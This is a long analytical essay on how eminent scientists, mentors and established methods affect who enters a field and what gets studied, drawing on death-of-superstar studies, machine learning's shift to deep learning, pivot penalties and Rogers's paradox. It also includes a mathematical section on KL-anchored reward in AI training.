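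Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to compete with someone so prominent. Outsiders' papers increased more after the death of a more eminent star. The increase was about 13% when the star's citations were above the median and about 4% when they were below it. For the star's research funding, split the same way, the increases were about 18% and 1%. The increase was also larger where the star had written a bigger share of the subfield's papers.

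A star can deter people in this way without doing anything. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, told Undark that scientists usually have far more ideas than time, so they consider whether a controversial one will take too much effort to get heard. It is easy to put off an idea that would annoy a famous scientist's whole community. Undark also describes a 2016 study in which two US government funding agencies examined why older scientists received so much more grant money than younger ones. The reason was that younger scientists applied less often, possibly because they didn't think they had much chance.

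The evidence on eminence is only a correlation, as Azoulay and colleagues say. The main results can count as effects of the deaths because the timing of a death is close to accidental. But the most eminent stars were not spread across subfields at random. Their subfields may also have had more money or more promising problems, which might have attracted newcomers once there was room.

The finding also changed between versions of the study. In a 2015 draft that used the same 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found no relationship between the rise in outsiders' papers and the star's citations. If anything, the rise was slightly larger after the deaths of less cited and less well-funded stars. The draft used citations per year of career while the published article used total citations, which might explain some of the change, but not why the funding result reversed. The estimated fall in collaborators'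 papers also shrank from 40% to 20.7%, while the estimated rise in outsiders' papers changed little, from 8% to 8.6%. We can therefore be fairly confident that outsiders enter after a star's death, but much less confident that the star's eminence had kept them out.

The draft put more weight on the people the star left behind, and the published article keeps a version of this explanation. Among the more highly cited half of the stars, outsiders' papers rose by 22% in subfields whose papers were relatively varied and by 7% in those whose papers were very similar. They rose by 14% where co-authorship was loose and by 7% where it was cliquish, meaning that two people who had both written with a third had usually written with each other. They also rose less in subfields that cited their own literature more than other subfields did. All three differences are in the same direction, but none is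 statistically significant.

Collaborators in influential positions may have kept some subfields closed. After the star's death, outsiders' papers increased by 14% in subfields where no former collaborators had served on NIH grant panels, but did not increase where some had. Outsiders' papers also rose less where the collaborators had written many editorials, often a sign that they edited journals, or had received a large share of the subfield's grants. But fewer than a tenth of the subfields in the grant-panel comparison had unusually many collaborators on panels, and these are again correlations. They could also arise because thriving subfields tend to have more members on grant panels and fewer neglected problems for newcomers to pick up.

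No one asked the newcomers why they entered the field, and some may not have known that the star had died. Undark raises the possibility that journals had space to fill once the star's collaborators were writing less, so they accepted papers they would otherwise have rejected. If that were the main reason, most of the extra papers would probably be mediocre, but the increase was in highly cited ones.

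### Dominance and stubbornness

Planck complained that his opponents would not be convinced. To test that, researchers would need to know what the stars thought of the ideas newcomers later brought in, and whether the stars' collaborators changed their minds afterwards. Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, citations and grants, so they did not observe anyone accepting or rejecting an idea. A star might have welcomed an approach that nobody dared to propose. Azoulay told Undark that the researchers don't know whether the newcomers were turning against the star.

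The increase in work by outsiders came mostly after the deaths of stars who died relatively young. The 2015 draft found no detectable increase after the deaths of stars aged 61 or over. This is a rough test of the claim that outsiders stay away because scientists become obstacles as they grow older, which predicts the largest increase after the oldest stars died. Some of the older stars had probably begun to withdraw from their subfields, so their deaths made less difference, but that would also mean that a star's current influence matters more than age.

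The study therefore supports one of the three claims that people make in Planck's name, the one about eminence. It does not support the claim about age, which also did poorly in the studies of how scientists received evolution and plate tectonics. As for replacement, the people who came in were new to the subfield but not to science, and they partly replaced the collaborators, most of whom were still alive. As far as anyone knows, the collaborators had not changed their minds but were publishing less on the subject.

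A community can be closed to an idea even if each of its members would consider it fairly. Suppose that 50 researchers work on a problem, and that most of them trained with the same person, use that person's methods and review one another's papers. An outsider with a different method might persuade any of them in an afternoon, but would first have to spend two years producing results, without knowing whether reviewers would see the point, instead of doing something safer. A survey of the 50 researchers' open-mindedness would not detect this problem. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* similarly notes that a dominant group can set a field's agenda without being conscious of it.

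### What the star's co-authors lost

Before studying outsiders, two of the same economists had studied the stars' co-authors. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after a star died, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. According to Undark, the economists had expected co-authors to compete for the vacant position, or perhaps to settle on a successor. The study used only sudden deaths, of 112 stars aged 67 or younger, and matched each surviving co-author with a similar scientist whose own famous co-author was still alive.

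Co-authors seem to suffer more from losing the star's ideas than from losing the star's connections. In these 5,267 pairs of stars and co-authors, Azoulay and colleagues found that the loss was greater for people who worked on topics close to the star's, and for co-authors of the most highly cited stars. If connections were the main reason, the loss should have been greatest for co-authors of stars with influence at the NIH, or for the star's former trainees, but they found no such differences. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* also fits this explanation, since it found that the sudden deaths of superstars did not affect how their collaborators' own networks developed.

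After a star's death, co-authors' total output fell by 5 to 8%, much less than the 20.7% fall in what collaborators published in the star's subfield. The two studies used different samples and measures, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but many collaborators probably moved to other subjects instead of giving up research.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, re-examined the effect on co-authors using 63 unexpected deaths between 1995 and 2008. They measured the distance between two scientists by the journals they published in, treating journals as close if they cited similar sources. Only co-authors close to the star produced significantly less high-quality work after the death. The total number of papers fell for close and very distant co-authors, and fell least for those in between.

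Si and Wang's explanation is that close colleagues learn from a star, while distant ones depend on the star for skills they lack. A biologist who relies on a statistician, for instance, can't easily finish the analysis alone. They conclude that a moderate distance best balances the two benefits. That doesn't quite follow, because co-authors at a moderate distance may have lost little only because they had been getting the least from the star. The result therefore doesn't support the separate finding that mentees do best at a moderate distance from their mentors.

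### Was the subfield better off?

The arrival of outsiders after stars die doesn't mean the stars were a net harm to science, since they were also a source of ideas for the people around them. Azoulay and colleagues mainly compare a subfield after the star's death with the same subfield in the star's last years, and the boost was largest where the star's research area had been losing momentum by then. Someone who opened up a subject at 35 and dominated it at 60 might have done far more good than harm overall, because without that person there might have been no subfield for the newcomers to enter.

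Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers' total output did not rise, whether measured in papers or in grants. Their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects, and nobody knows how valuable those other papers would have been. If a good immunologist moves into yeast genetics, yeast genetics may improve while immunology gets slightly worse.

Azoulay and colleagues mention two ways dominance could be useful. A young field may progress faster if its members share assumptions and methods, which a leader can enforce. The prospect of one day shaping a field may also encourage people to take risks early in their careers. Some newcomers eventually become stars, and Azoulay told the American Economic Association that those who are blocked now will later block others. Azoulay and colleagues can't determine from the data how these benefits compare with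 the harm of discouraging outsiders, and they decline to make policy recommendations.

They also warn against applying the result to other sciences. Where research depends on an expensive instrument, as in particle physics, the people who already control access to it are likely to take over from a dead leader. Where people work alone or in very small groups, outsiders may face fewer obstacles in the first place. None of the later studies of co-authors repeats the comparison of outsiders in another science.

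### Followers of living stars

Researchers can also study a star's influence without relying on a death, but the comparison is less convincing without that chance event. Kelty and colleagues did this in physics. They defined superstars as the top 0.1% of authors by h-index, which is the largest number *h* for which someone has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. This gave 303 superstars among 292,394 authors in the American Physical Society's journals.

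To measure innovation, they analysed about 250,000 abstracts and counted the pairs of terms that each paper was the first to combine. The superstars scored about ten times as high as other authors. Prolific authors tended to score higher, which may explain part of this gap, but the superstars had clearly not become famous by repeating others.

Kelty and colleagues ranked the authors who cited each superstar by how often they did so. Papers by the top 10% received about 40% more citations each than papers by the bottom half, but were also about 8% more similar to one another. When the researchers excluded papers written jointly with superstars, authors who cited superstars in a larger share of their papers introduced fewer new combinations. Following a star may not have made these authors less innovative, since people with fewer new ideas may be more inclined to work on what is already popular.

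Kelty and colleagues also compared two kinds of young physicist. "Early collaborators" had written at least half of the papers from their first five years with superstars. "Early innovators" had neither worked with superstars nor cited them, and were in the top 10% for innovation over the same period. The early collaborators published more and received more citations, particularly in their first ten years. Without the papers they wrote with superstars, they published less than the early innovators and received about as many citations per paper. The early innovators also remained more innovative throughout their careers.

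This is less damaging to the superstars than it sounds. Kelty and colleagues selected one group for being innovative and the other for its choice of co-authors, so we should expect the first group to be more innovative. A fairer test would compare young physicists who were equally innovative before some of them began working with a superstar. Removing the joint papers also removes much of the early collaborators' work, possibly including their best.

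In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) followed 28,504 of the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues built and looked for sudden losses of attention. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its drop in citations over two years was among the most extreme 0.5% of all two-year changes. By that definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed at some point.

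A subfield was more likely to collapse when the scientists citing it were close to its authors in the collaboration network. As that distance fell from one standard deviation above average to one below, the odds of collapse rose by about 74%. Collapse was also more likely in subfields where superstars had written a larger share of the papers, and in those where the stars' collaborators held more of the NIH funding.

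Kang and colleagues give the example of research on regenerating the heart with stem cells. Around 2000, Piero Anversa and his collaborators reported that these cells could repair damaged heart muscle. The group sat on journals' editorial boards and NIH grant panels, and Anversa reviewed hundreds of papers for one leading journal. Other laboratories could not replicate the early findings, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers amid allegations of fabricated data. The collapse also hurt researchers who had been studying heart regeneration more rigorously. So some leaders do control grants and journals, even if very few of the 452 stars did, but a case involving misconduct is weak evidence about ordinary stars.

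Kang and colleagues suggest that people overrate a star's early findings and lose interest when others fail to extend them. But the association could have a simpler cause. Most subfields that collapsed had been cited unusually often beforehand, and famous authors attract attention quickly, so their subfields may just have had more citations to lose. A sharp drop in citations also doesn't prove that the work was wrong.

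Funding declined more slowly than attention. Papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six grants per subfield. Scientists who had published in a subfield just before it collapsed were less productive five and ten years later than those who had published in it earlier. The earlier group may have been better established, but the later group had also worked on a subject that others were about to abandon.

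## When does staying close to one's past work become a cost?

A field can abandon its established researchers' methods while those researchers are still working. Machine learning did this after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Many researchers had dismissed neural networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant, but over the following years these networks displaced much of the statistical work at the field's leading conferences. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), Honglin Bao and colleagues examined what happened to researchers who stayed close to their earlier work.

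Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, two of the field's leading conferences. On average, these people had been publishing for over a decade when the shift began. For every year up to 2022, they counted each person's papers at the two conferences and ranked each paper's citations from 0 to 100 against those of other papers from the same conference and year. They measured a researcher's impact in a given year as the average rank of the researcher's papers from that year.

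### How to measure persistence

Bao and colleagues define persistence as the similarity between a researcher's papers in one year and all of that researcher's earlier papers at the two conferences. They score it from 0 to 100 by using a language model to compare titles and abstracts, much as Xing and colleagues did for mentees and mentors. Short texts tend to look different from long ones regardless of subject, so Bao and colleagues compare equal numbers of papers. For a researcher with three papers this year and 20 earlier ones, they compare the three with three chosen at random from the 20, repeat this 1,000 times and average the results. The typical score was about 41.

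The score falls when a researcher changes either problems or methods, so someone who had always worked on face recognition and switched to neural networks for the same task would seem to have moved away from their earlier work.

Bao and colleagues then fitted a regression:

impact = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × after + other factors

Here "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The other factors include the researcher's impact in the previous year, the number and standing of their co-authors, a constant for each researcher, and a constant for each year. With a constant for each researcher, the regression compares people with themselves in other years, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the result.

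β₁ was almost exactly zero, so persistence had no detectable relationship with impact before 2013. β₂ was −0.177, which means that ten extra points of persistence went with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower after the shift. Persistence went with more papers in both periods. Ten extra points went with about 0.23 more papers a year before 2013 and 0.28 more afterwards.

The loss of impact is modest, and all the measured factors together account for only about 3% of the year-to-year variation in a researcher's impact. The estimate also comes from 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, because measuring persistence requires papers from more than one year.

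### Who was slow to move?

Researchers who had been successful before, and those in teams that had long worked together, stayed closer to their earlier work. Success here mostly means publishing a lot. In the 2025 version of the study, each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, while a citation rank ten points higher was associated with only 0.15 more. This is probably because people with a method that reliably produces papers have more to lose by giving it up.

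Part of the link between persistence and productivity could be a measurement artifact. If a researcher publishes only one paper in a year and it is unusual, that year's work can look very different from their past work, whereas one unusual paper among ten matters less. Matching the number of papers on each side of the comparison may not remove this problem, because a prolific researcher would still have ten on each side and the other researcher only one.

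Experience can also stop people from noticing a better method. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili describe a classic demonstration in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*. In 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable in the same way. He then gave them puzzles that also had a much simpler solution, and none of them found it. After the first five puzzles, Luchins briefly warned another group to be careful, and more than 60% of them found the simpler solution.

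Some established researchers led machine learning's shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2013, supporters of deep learning founded their own conference, ICLR. That year, 65 of the 5,359 researchers accounted for 77% of the papers ICLR accepted.

### Why did most researchers stay in the middle?

After 2012, most researchers changed direction somewhat without abandoning their earlier work. The table counts each year in which a researcher published, and its last column is calculated from the counts Bao and colleagues report.

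| Persistence score | Share of researchers' publishing years | Share of papers | Chance that a year was in the top tenth for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 25–50 | 59.7% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
| 50–75 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| 75–100 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

The last column exaggerates the disadvantage of the most persistent researchers. They published about four times the average number of papers a year, and a year's impact is the mean across that year's papers. Someone with eight papers therefore needs nearly all of them to do well to have an outstanding year, which someone with one paper can have with a single success.

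The 2025 version reported that impact rose most for people in the middle band, which would have resembled the inverted U for mentees' distance from their mentors. For the revision, Bao and colleagues divided persistence into ten bands and instead found that average impact was highest for the largest departures from past work and fell with every step towards greater persistence.

Staying very close to earlier work seems to have hurt researchers' rankings. Those who scored 70–80 for persistence ranked about seven points lower than those who scored 30–40, a clear difference. It's less clear that a radical change was better than a moderate one. Researchers who scored 10–20 ranked about three points higher than the 30–40 group, but the margin of error includes zero.

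Bao and colleagues offer three explanations for why people clustered in the middle. One is that researchers might want both many papers and high impact, and settle for some of each. But multiplying a researcher's papers by their average rank gives a total that keeps rising the closer they stay to their past work, so anyone maximizing that total would have changed as little as possible. A compromise makes sense only if each additional paper, or each additional point of impact, matters less than the last.

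They might also have wanted to move further but lacked the time to learn new methods or the funding to use them. Or the researchers who moved furthest may have been those with the most to gain, perhaps because their mathematical skills transferred well to neural networks. In that case, the others might have gained little by following them. We can't tell from the data which of these explanations is right.

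### Did persistence itself reduce impact?

A persistent researcher might lose citations because fewer people work on the old topic. To check this, Bao and colleagues sorted papers into 30 topics and compared each paper with others on the same topic from the same year. The estimated penalty shrank by about a fifth, so the popularity of topics seems to explain only a small part of it. But with only 30 topics, one topic could easily contain both a declining method and its replacement.

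Another concern is that the number of researchers in the sample who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the time and effort of adapting. But the sample includes everyone who published even once between 2003 and 2012, so people who happened to publish only in 2012 would have dropped out the next year anyway.

Those who left had mostly published little, and they were not clearly more or less persistent than those who stayed. The penalty grew slightly when Bao and colleagues put them back into the analysis at their earlier level of impact, and it vanished when the analysis assumed that everyone who left had no impact at all. That last assumption is extreme, because people's impact elsewhere doesn't fall to zero when they stop publishing at two conferences.

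In a separate comparison, Bao and colleagues formed 926 pairs of researchers who looked similar before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison discards much of the information in the main analysis because it gives each person one label for the whole decade, but it still makes the loss of impact less certain than the gain in output.

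Even if there is a penalty, it wouldn't show that persistent researchers did worse work. Reviewers at the two conferences became more interested in deep learning over the same period, and Bao and colleagues can't separate the effect of that change from differences in quality.

### The cost of moving

Across science, researchers who move away from their earlier work usually get fewer citations for the new work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far millions of papers and patents were from their authors' previous work. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cited with those its author had cited before. A cardiologist who had always cited heart journals and now mostly cited computer science journals would have made a large pivot. The larger the pivot, the less impact the new work tended to have. This was also true when an outside event, such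 as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew scientists into a new area, so a sudden change in what the world needs doesn't by itself remove the penalty.

An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper suggested in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the rewards of a pivot might come at a different time from those of familiar work. If they come later, counting citations too early would exaggerate the penalty. The reviewer also questioned measuring pivots by the journals a scientist cites instead of by field, since a scientist can start citing different journals without changing subject.

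People who pivot may do worse because they lack knowledge, or because nobody in the new field knows them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps separate these reasons by studying doctoral applicants, who have little reputation to lose. Those applying from another discipline were already at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive.

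Such applicants who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. If admissions committees had merely been prejudiced against them, the few who got in should have done unusually well. Their results suggest that the committees had some reason for caution, although a department that is wary of outsiders may also give them less help once they arrive.

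*Become a better you* (2021) reports the opposite pattern over longer periods. It compares scientists' early papers with their later ones and finds that impact rose most for those who changed direction most. This can be true even if each pivot carries a penalty. Suppose a chemist's papers usually rank at the 50th percentile for citations. After moving to a new field, the chemist writes three papers that rank at the 35th percentile and then ten that rank at the 60th. An analysis of single papers would treat the first three as pivots and show that they did badly. But the thirteen papers in the new field average about the 54th percentile, so an analysis of the whole career would show an improvement.

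The career comparison probably overstates the benefit of changing fields. Scientists whose early papers did badly have more reason to leave their field and more room to improve, and the comparison leaves out anyone who moved and then stopped publishing, because they have no later papers.

### Familiar and risky projects

A scientist can stay in one field for decades and still take risks within it. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studies such choices in biomedical chemistry. It uses about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked if an article mentions both. Between 1983 and 2008, about 86% of the links in new articles repeated known ones. Another 12% joined known chemicals that no earlier article had linked, and 2% involved a chemical new to the literature.

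These proportions hardly changed over the 25 years, although the number of untried pairs grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Most untried pairs are surely not worth studying. Still, scientists apparently didn't explore more as the opportunities multiplied.

Articles with only familiar links received an average of 8.38 citations in their first three years. Those with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. Unfamiliar work therefore pays better if it succeeds, but some projects never lead to a publication. For a new link to be as good a bet as a familiar one, its chance of success must be at least

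8.38 ÷ 11.00 ≈ 0.76

times as high. For a new chemical, the figure is 8.38 ÷ 12.90 ≈ 0.65. If 80% of familiar projects lead to a publication, about 61% of projects on new links and 52% of those on new chemicals would have to do so.

Foster and colleagues think the true success rates are probably lower, which would make familiar projects the best way to collect citations. They could not measure those rates because their data contain no failed projects. This conclusion also depends on scientists caring only about their average number of citations. Those who hope for a major prize might sensibly accept a lower average for a better chance of an exceptional result, and the winners of 137 prizes did introduce new chemicals and new links within a specialty more often than other scientists.

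The best choice for a single project can therefore be a poor one to repeat throughout a career. A researcher who always chose the safest project would publish steadily but have little chance of a major discovery. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* quotes Evans's suggestion that funders support investigators independently of particular projects, so that each investigator can spread risk across several projects.

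### When faster change helps specialists

Rapid change does not always make old expertise less valuable. Specialists did not suffer, for example, when Soviet mathematics became available to the rest of the world. The Soviet government had largely prevented its mathematicians from publishing abroad or talking to foreigners. After 1989, decades of their results suddenly reached everyone else, and some branches of mathematics gained far more than others.

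Teodoridis and colleagues used this event to study 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union. They classified people as specialists if all their papers from the 1980s were in one of 33 subfields, and as generalists if the breadth of their papers put them in the top tenth. They matched 2,038 specialists with as many generalists with similar publication records. Generalists did better in subfields that changed more slowly, but specialists gained the advantage where change sped up, and also became more desirable as collaborators there.

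Part of the conflict with the machine-learning results comes from the choice of measure. One main outcome for the mathematicians was their number of papers weighted by citations, which rewards people who publish a lot. Bao and colleagues found that persistent machine-learning researchers also did better after 2012 on a similar measure, the number of papers multiplied by their average rank, and did worse only on the average impact of their papers.

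The two changes also affected existing expertise differently. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The new results were valuable to Diaconis because he already knew the problem so well. In machine learning, neural networks often did the same job as older methods but better, so experience refining those methods became less useful. The pandemic was different again, because it created urgent new questions without making a cardiologist's knowledge of the heart obsolete.

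This suggests that the pace of change matters less than whether new work builds on what a researcher knows or replaces it. None of these studies directly tested that explanation, and there is only one case from each of the two fields. But it would explain why specialists gained in mathematics, why most pivots put researchers at a disadvantage, and why persistence came to do the same in machine learning.

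Researchers may not be able to tell in time which kind of change they face. Bao and colleagues estimated the penalty separately for each year and found essentially none from 2013 to 2015. It appeared gradually after that, and by 2022 ten extra points of persistence was associated with a citation rank almost three points lower. Someone who waited a few years before changing direction probably lost little, but anyone relying on citations to decide whether to change would have had no warning during those years.

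## In theory, how much weight should inherited judgment get?

A researcher who can't tell how a field is about to change still has to decide how much to trust what a mentor taught. In simple cases, the researcher can use probability theory to calculate an exact answer by treating the mentor's view as equivalent to evidence from some number of past projects.

Suppose a mentor thinks that a certain kind of project succeeds 30% of the time, and the student considers this opinion as good as a record of 6 successes in 20 projects. The student then runs five such projects, and four succeed. The best estimate pools the two records:

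(6 + 4) ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.40

The student's own success rate is 80%, but the estimate has moved only from 0.30 to 0.40, because the mentor's view supplies 20 of the 25 projects. If the student eventually runs 40 projects and 32 succeed, the student's own rate is still 80%, but the estimate is now much higher:

(6 + 32) ÷ (20 + 40) ≈ 0.63

Statisticians call the mentor's view, which counts as 20 projects here, a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing new evidence. The calculation applies Bayes's theorem to a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. The strength of the anchor is the number of projects the mentor's view counts as. With 20, the estimate reaches 0.55, halfway between the mentor's rate and the student's, after 20 of the student's own projects. If the mentor's view counted as 100 projects, getting halfway would take 100.

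It's much harder to say what a mentor's view is worth, partly because someone who has run 100 projects may have forgotten most of the failures. Agreement among experts can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Several people each privately draw three marbles, then announce in turn which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, you have drawn two blue and one red, and the first three people have all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds. But the second might have drawn mostly blue and said red just because the first did, and the third would have said red whatever they drew. The three announcements therefore give you little more than one person's evidence. A student whose three advisers all trained in the same lab may be in a similar position.

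### Out-of-date evidence and noisy results

The mentor's projects may also date from a time when different methods worked, as was true of much machine learning experience after 2012. A student who thinks the old projects are half as informative can count them as 3 successes in 10. After four successes in five, the estimate is 7 ÷ 15, or about 0.47, compared with 0.40 if the old projects get full weight.

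This discount is the same whatever the student finds, so it ignores evidence from the student's own results about whether the mentor's record still applies. Suppose the student starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the record still applies and a 50% chance that it has become useless, in which case any success rate is equally likely. Four successes in five projects are about four times as probable if the record is useless, so the chance that it still applies falls to about 20%, and the estimated success rate jumps to about 0.65. If only one of the five had succeeded, the chance that the record still applies would have risen to about 67%. The student's estimate therefore stays close to the mentor's record while the results agree with it and moves away quickly when they don't.

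The student should make the opposite adjustment when results are noisy. If luck affects results so much that five are worth only two reliable ones, the student should count them as 1.6 successes in 2, which makes the estimate 7.6 ÷ 22, or about 0.35. Forty such results would bring it to 0.52, compared with 0.63 if they were reliable.

Noise averages out over enough projects, but a systematic mistake doesn't. A student who regularly mistakes flukes for successes might record 32 successes in 40 projects and confidently move away from the judgment of a mentor who was right.

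All these calculations assume that the student runs the projects whatever the mentor thinks. Suppose a student expects method A to work 25% of the time and method B 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. If the student always uses the method that looks better, they will use B, find that it works as well as expected, and never discover that A is better, no matter how much experience they gain with B. An inherited belief can last a whole career this way, however open the student is to persuasion, because nobody collects the evidence against it.

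### The formula for anchoring an AI system

Developers who anchor an AI system to a reference version usually train it to maximize

expected reward − β × divergence from the reference

The number β sets the strength of the anchor. To measure the divergence, they take each option's new share of the system's choices, multiply it by the natural logarithm of (new share ÷ reference share), and add up the results. The total is zero if the shares haven't changed. The best new shares then follow a simple rule:

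new share is proportional to reference share × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here exp(x) means *e* to the power x, where *e* is about 2.718. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Imagine moving a little of the system's effort from one topic to another. At the best shares no such move can bring an improvement, so the quantity

reward − β × ln(new share ÷ reference share)

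must be the same for every topic. Rearranging this gives the rule.

Suppose that human experts choose one topic 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β = 1, exp(1 ÷ 1) is about 2.72, so the second topic gets

(0.1 × 2.72) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72) ≈ 0.23

With β = 0.25, exp(1 ÷ 0.25) is about 54.6, and its share is

(0.1 × 54.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 54.6) ≈ 0.86

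With β = 1, the penalty is heavy enough that the system chooses the second topic only 23% of the time, even though that topic is plainly better. Keeping to the experts' shares gives a reward of 0.10 and no penalty. Always choosing the second topic gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of about 2.30, for a net of −1.30. Choosing it 23% of the time gives a reward of 0.23 and a penalty of 0.07, for a net of 0.16, and no other split does better.

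β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by four has the same effect on the shares as dividing β by four, so the same β can be a weak anchor for one developer and a strong one for another.

The rule is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know these shares as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists derived similar results in the 2000s, and that researchers training language models largely rediscovered them. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized reward amounts to getting as close as possible to these shares. The shares are therefore a target that a real training run may not reach.

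### Does the anchor fade?

The student's calculation uses Bayes's theorem, which multiplies a prior by a number for how well each possibility fits the evidence. The AI formula similarly multiplies the reference share by a number that depends on reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the two are mathematically the same, with the reference as the prior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof with β included. The "evidence" in this proof is the assumption that the system's choices are good, with reward measuring how good they are.

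The mentor's influence on the student fades, since 20 past projects count for little beside 4,000 new ones, but the pull of the reference doesn't fade if β stays fixed. With β = 1, the system gives the second topic only 23% of its choices even after a million experiments have confirmed that it is better. To make the anchor fade as the mentor's influence does, developers would have to reduce β roughly in inverse proportion to the number of results.

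Whether an AI should rely less on expert judgment as its own research results accumulate depends on what is wrong with those results. If they are noisy, it makes sense to reduce that reliance over time, because the noise averages out. If the reward measures the wrong thing, more results won't correct the error, and there is a good case for continuing to rely on experts.

The formula also describes what a system chooses, not what it believes. A system could correctly predict that the second topic will succeed and still seldom choose it, just as a geologist could accept plate tectonics but keep mapping the same mountains.

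### Topics that the reference never chooses

If the human experts never choose a topic, its reference share is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so the system will never choose it, however large the reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that even as the anchor weakens and β approaches zero, the best system still chooses only from options that the reference might have chosen.

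Language models hardly ever give an option a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have nearly the same effect. With β = 0.25, a topic with a reference share of 10% rises to 86%. A topic with the same reward but a reference share of 0.1% rises only to about 5%.

That calculation assumes the system already knows the rewards. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), the learner knows the reference but has to discover the rewards by trying options and seeing noisy results. A topic that the experts choose once in a million times will probably never come up in a thousand trials, so the system won't learn that it is good. According to the same paper, a method can also do very well on the penalized objective without being the best at earning reward. Testing how well a system has learned its penalized task therefore won't show whether the penalty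 was too strong.

### Does copying help a population?

A student who copies a good mentor saves years of trial and error, but a community of such students won't necessarily do better than one in which everyone starts from nothing. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* by imagining a species called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment that changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves what works, at some loss of fitness, while others copy a member of the previous generation.

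*Model 18*, an online tutorial, works through a version with numbers. Every animal starts with a fitness of 1 and gains 1 more if its behaviour suits the environment. Individual learners get this right half the time and pay 0.2 for trying, so their average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. In one generation in ten the environment changes, and all the old behaviours become wrong. The first copier, surrounded by individual learners, pays nothing and does better than they do:

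1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45

Copiers therefore multiply, but they increasingly copy one another, and fewer animals check what works now. The copiers' fitness falls until it equals that of the individual learners, when about 83% of the population are copiers. Everyone then has an average fitness of 1.3, the same as before anyone copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

Rogers's model shows that copying can benefit each copier without benefiting the group. It doesn't show that mentoring is useless, because it leaves out several things that students do to some extent. As Rogers noted, snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, can't improve what they have copied, and don't choose how to learn according to how good their information is.

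Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner who copies first and explores only if the result is unsatisfactory. In the tutorial's simulation, such learners almost take over the population. Once they have, copying gives the right behaviour about 82% of the time on average. The other 18% explore, and half of those succeed, so 91% end up right. Because few have to pay for exploring, average fitness is about

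1 + 0.91 − 0.04 = 1.87

Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy can fail if copying is very inaccurate or takes far more resources than exploring, or if the environment changes very often. How often exploration succeeds matters much less.

The plan has a more serious weakness when applied to research, because the learner has to notice that the copied behaviour has failed. An animal that eats the wrong mushroom soon finds out, but a scientist who chooses a poor problem may not know for years. Learners can miss many of their failures and still benefit, though. With the tutorial's numbers, learners who detected only half of their mistakes would still average about 1.74, provided they never mistook a success for a failure. Those who detected one mistake in ten would average 1.33, hardly better than if nobody had copied.

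*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extends the simulations to people and AI systems that learn from each other. It considers the possibility that learning from an AI makes people worse at learning about the world themselves. If the AI had learned from those same people, both could be copying without anyone checking what works.

### Dividing the work

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called the conflict between tradition and innovation the "essential tension" of research. Scientists need a deep commitment to what they have learned, partly because nobody can recognize an anomaly without firm expectations, but they must also be willing to give that commitment up. Kuhn added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, only the professional group needs to have both qualities at once, not each individual scientist.

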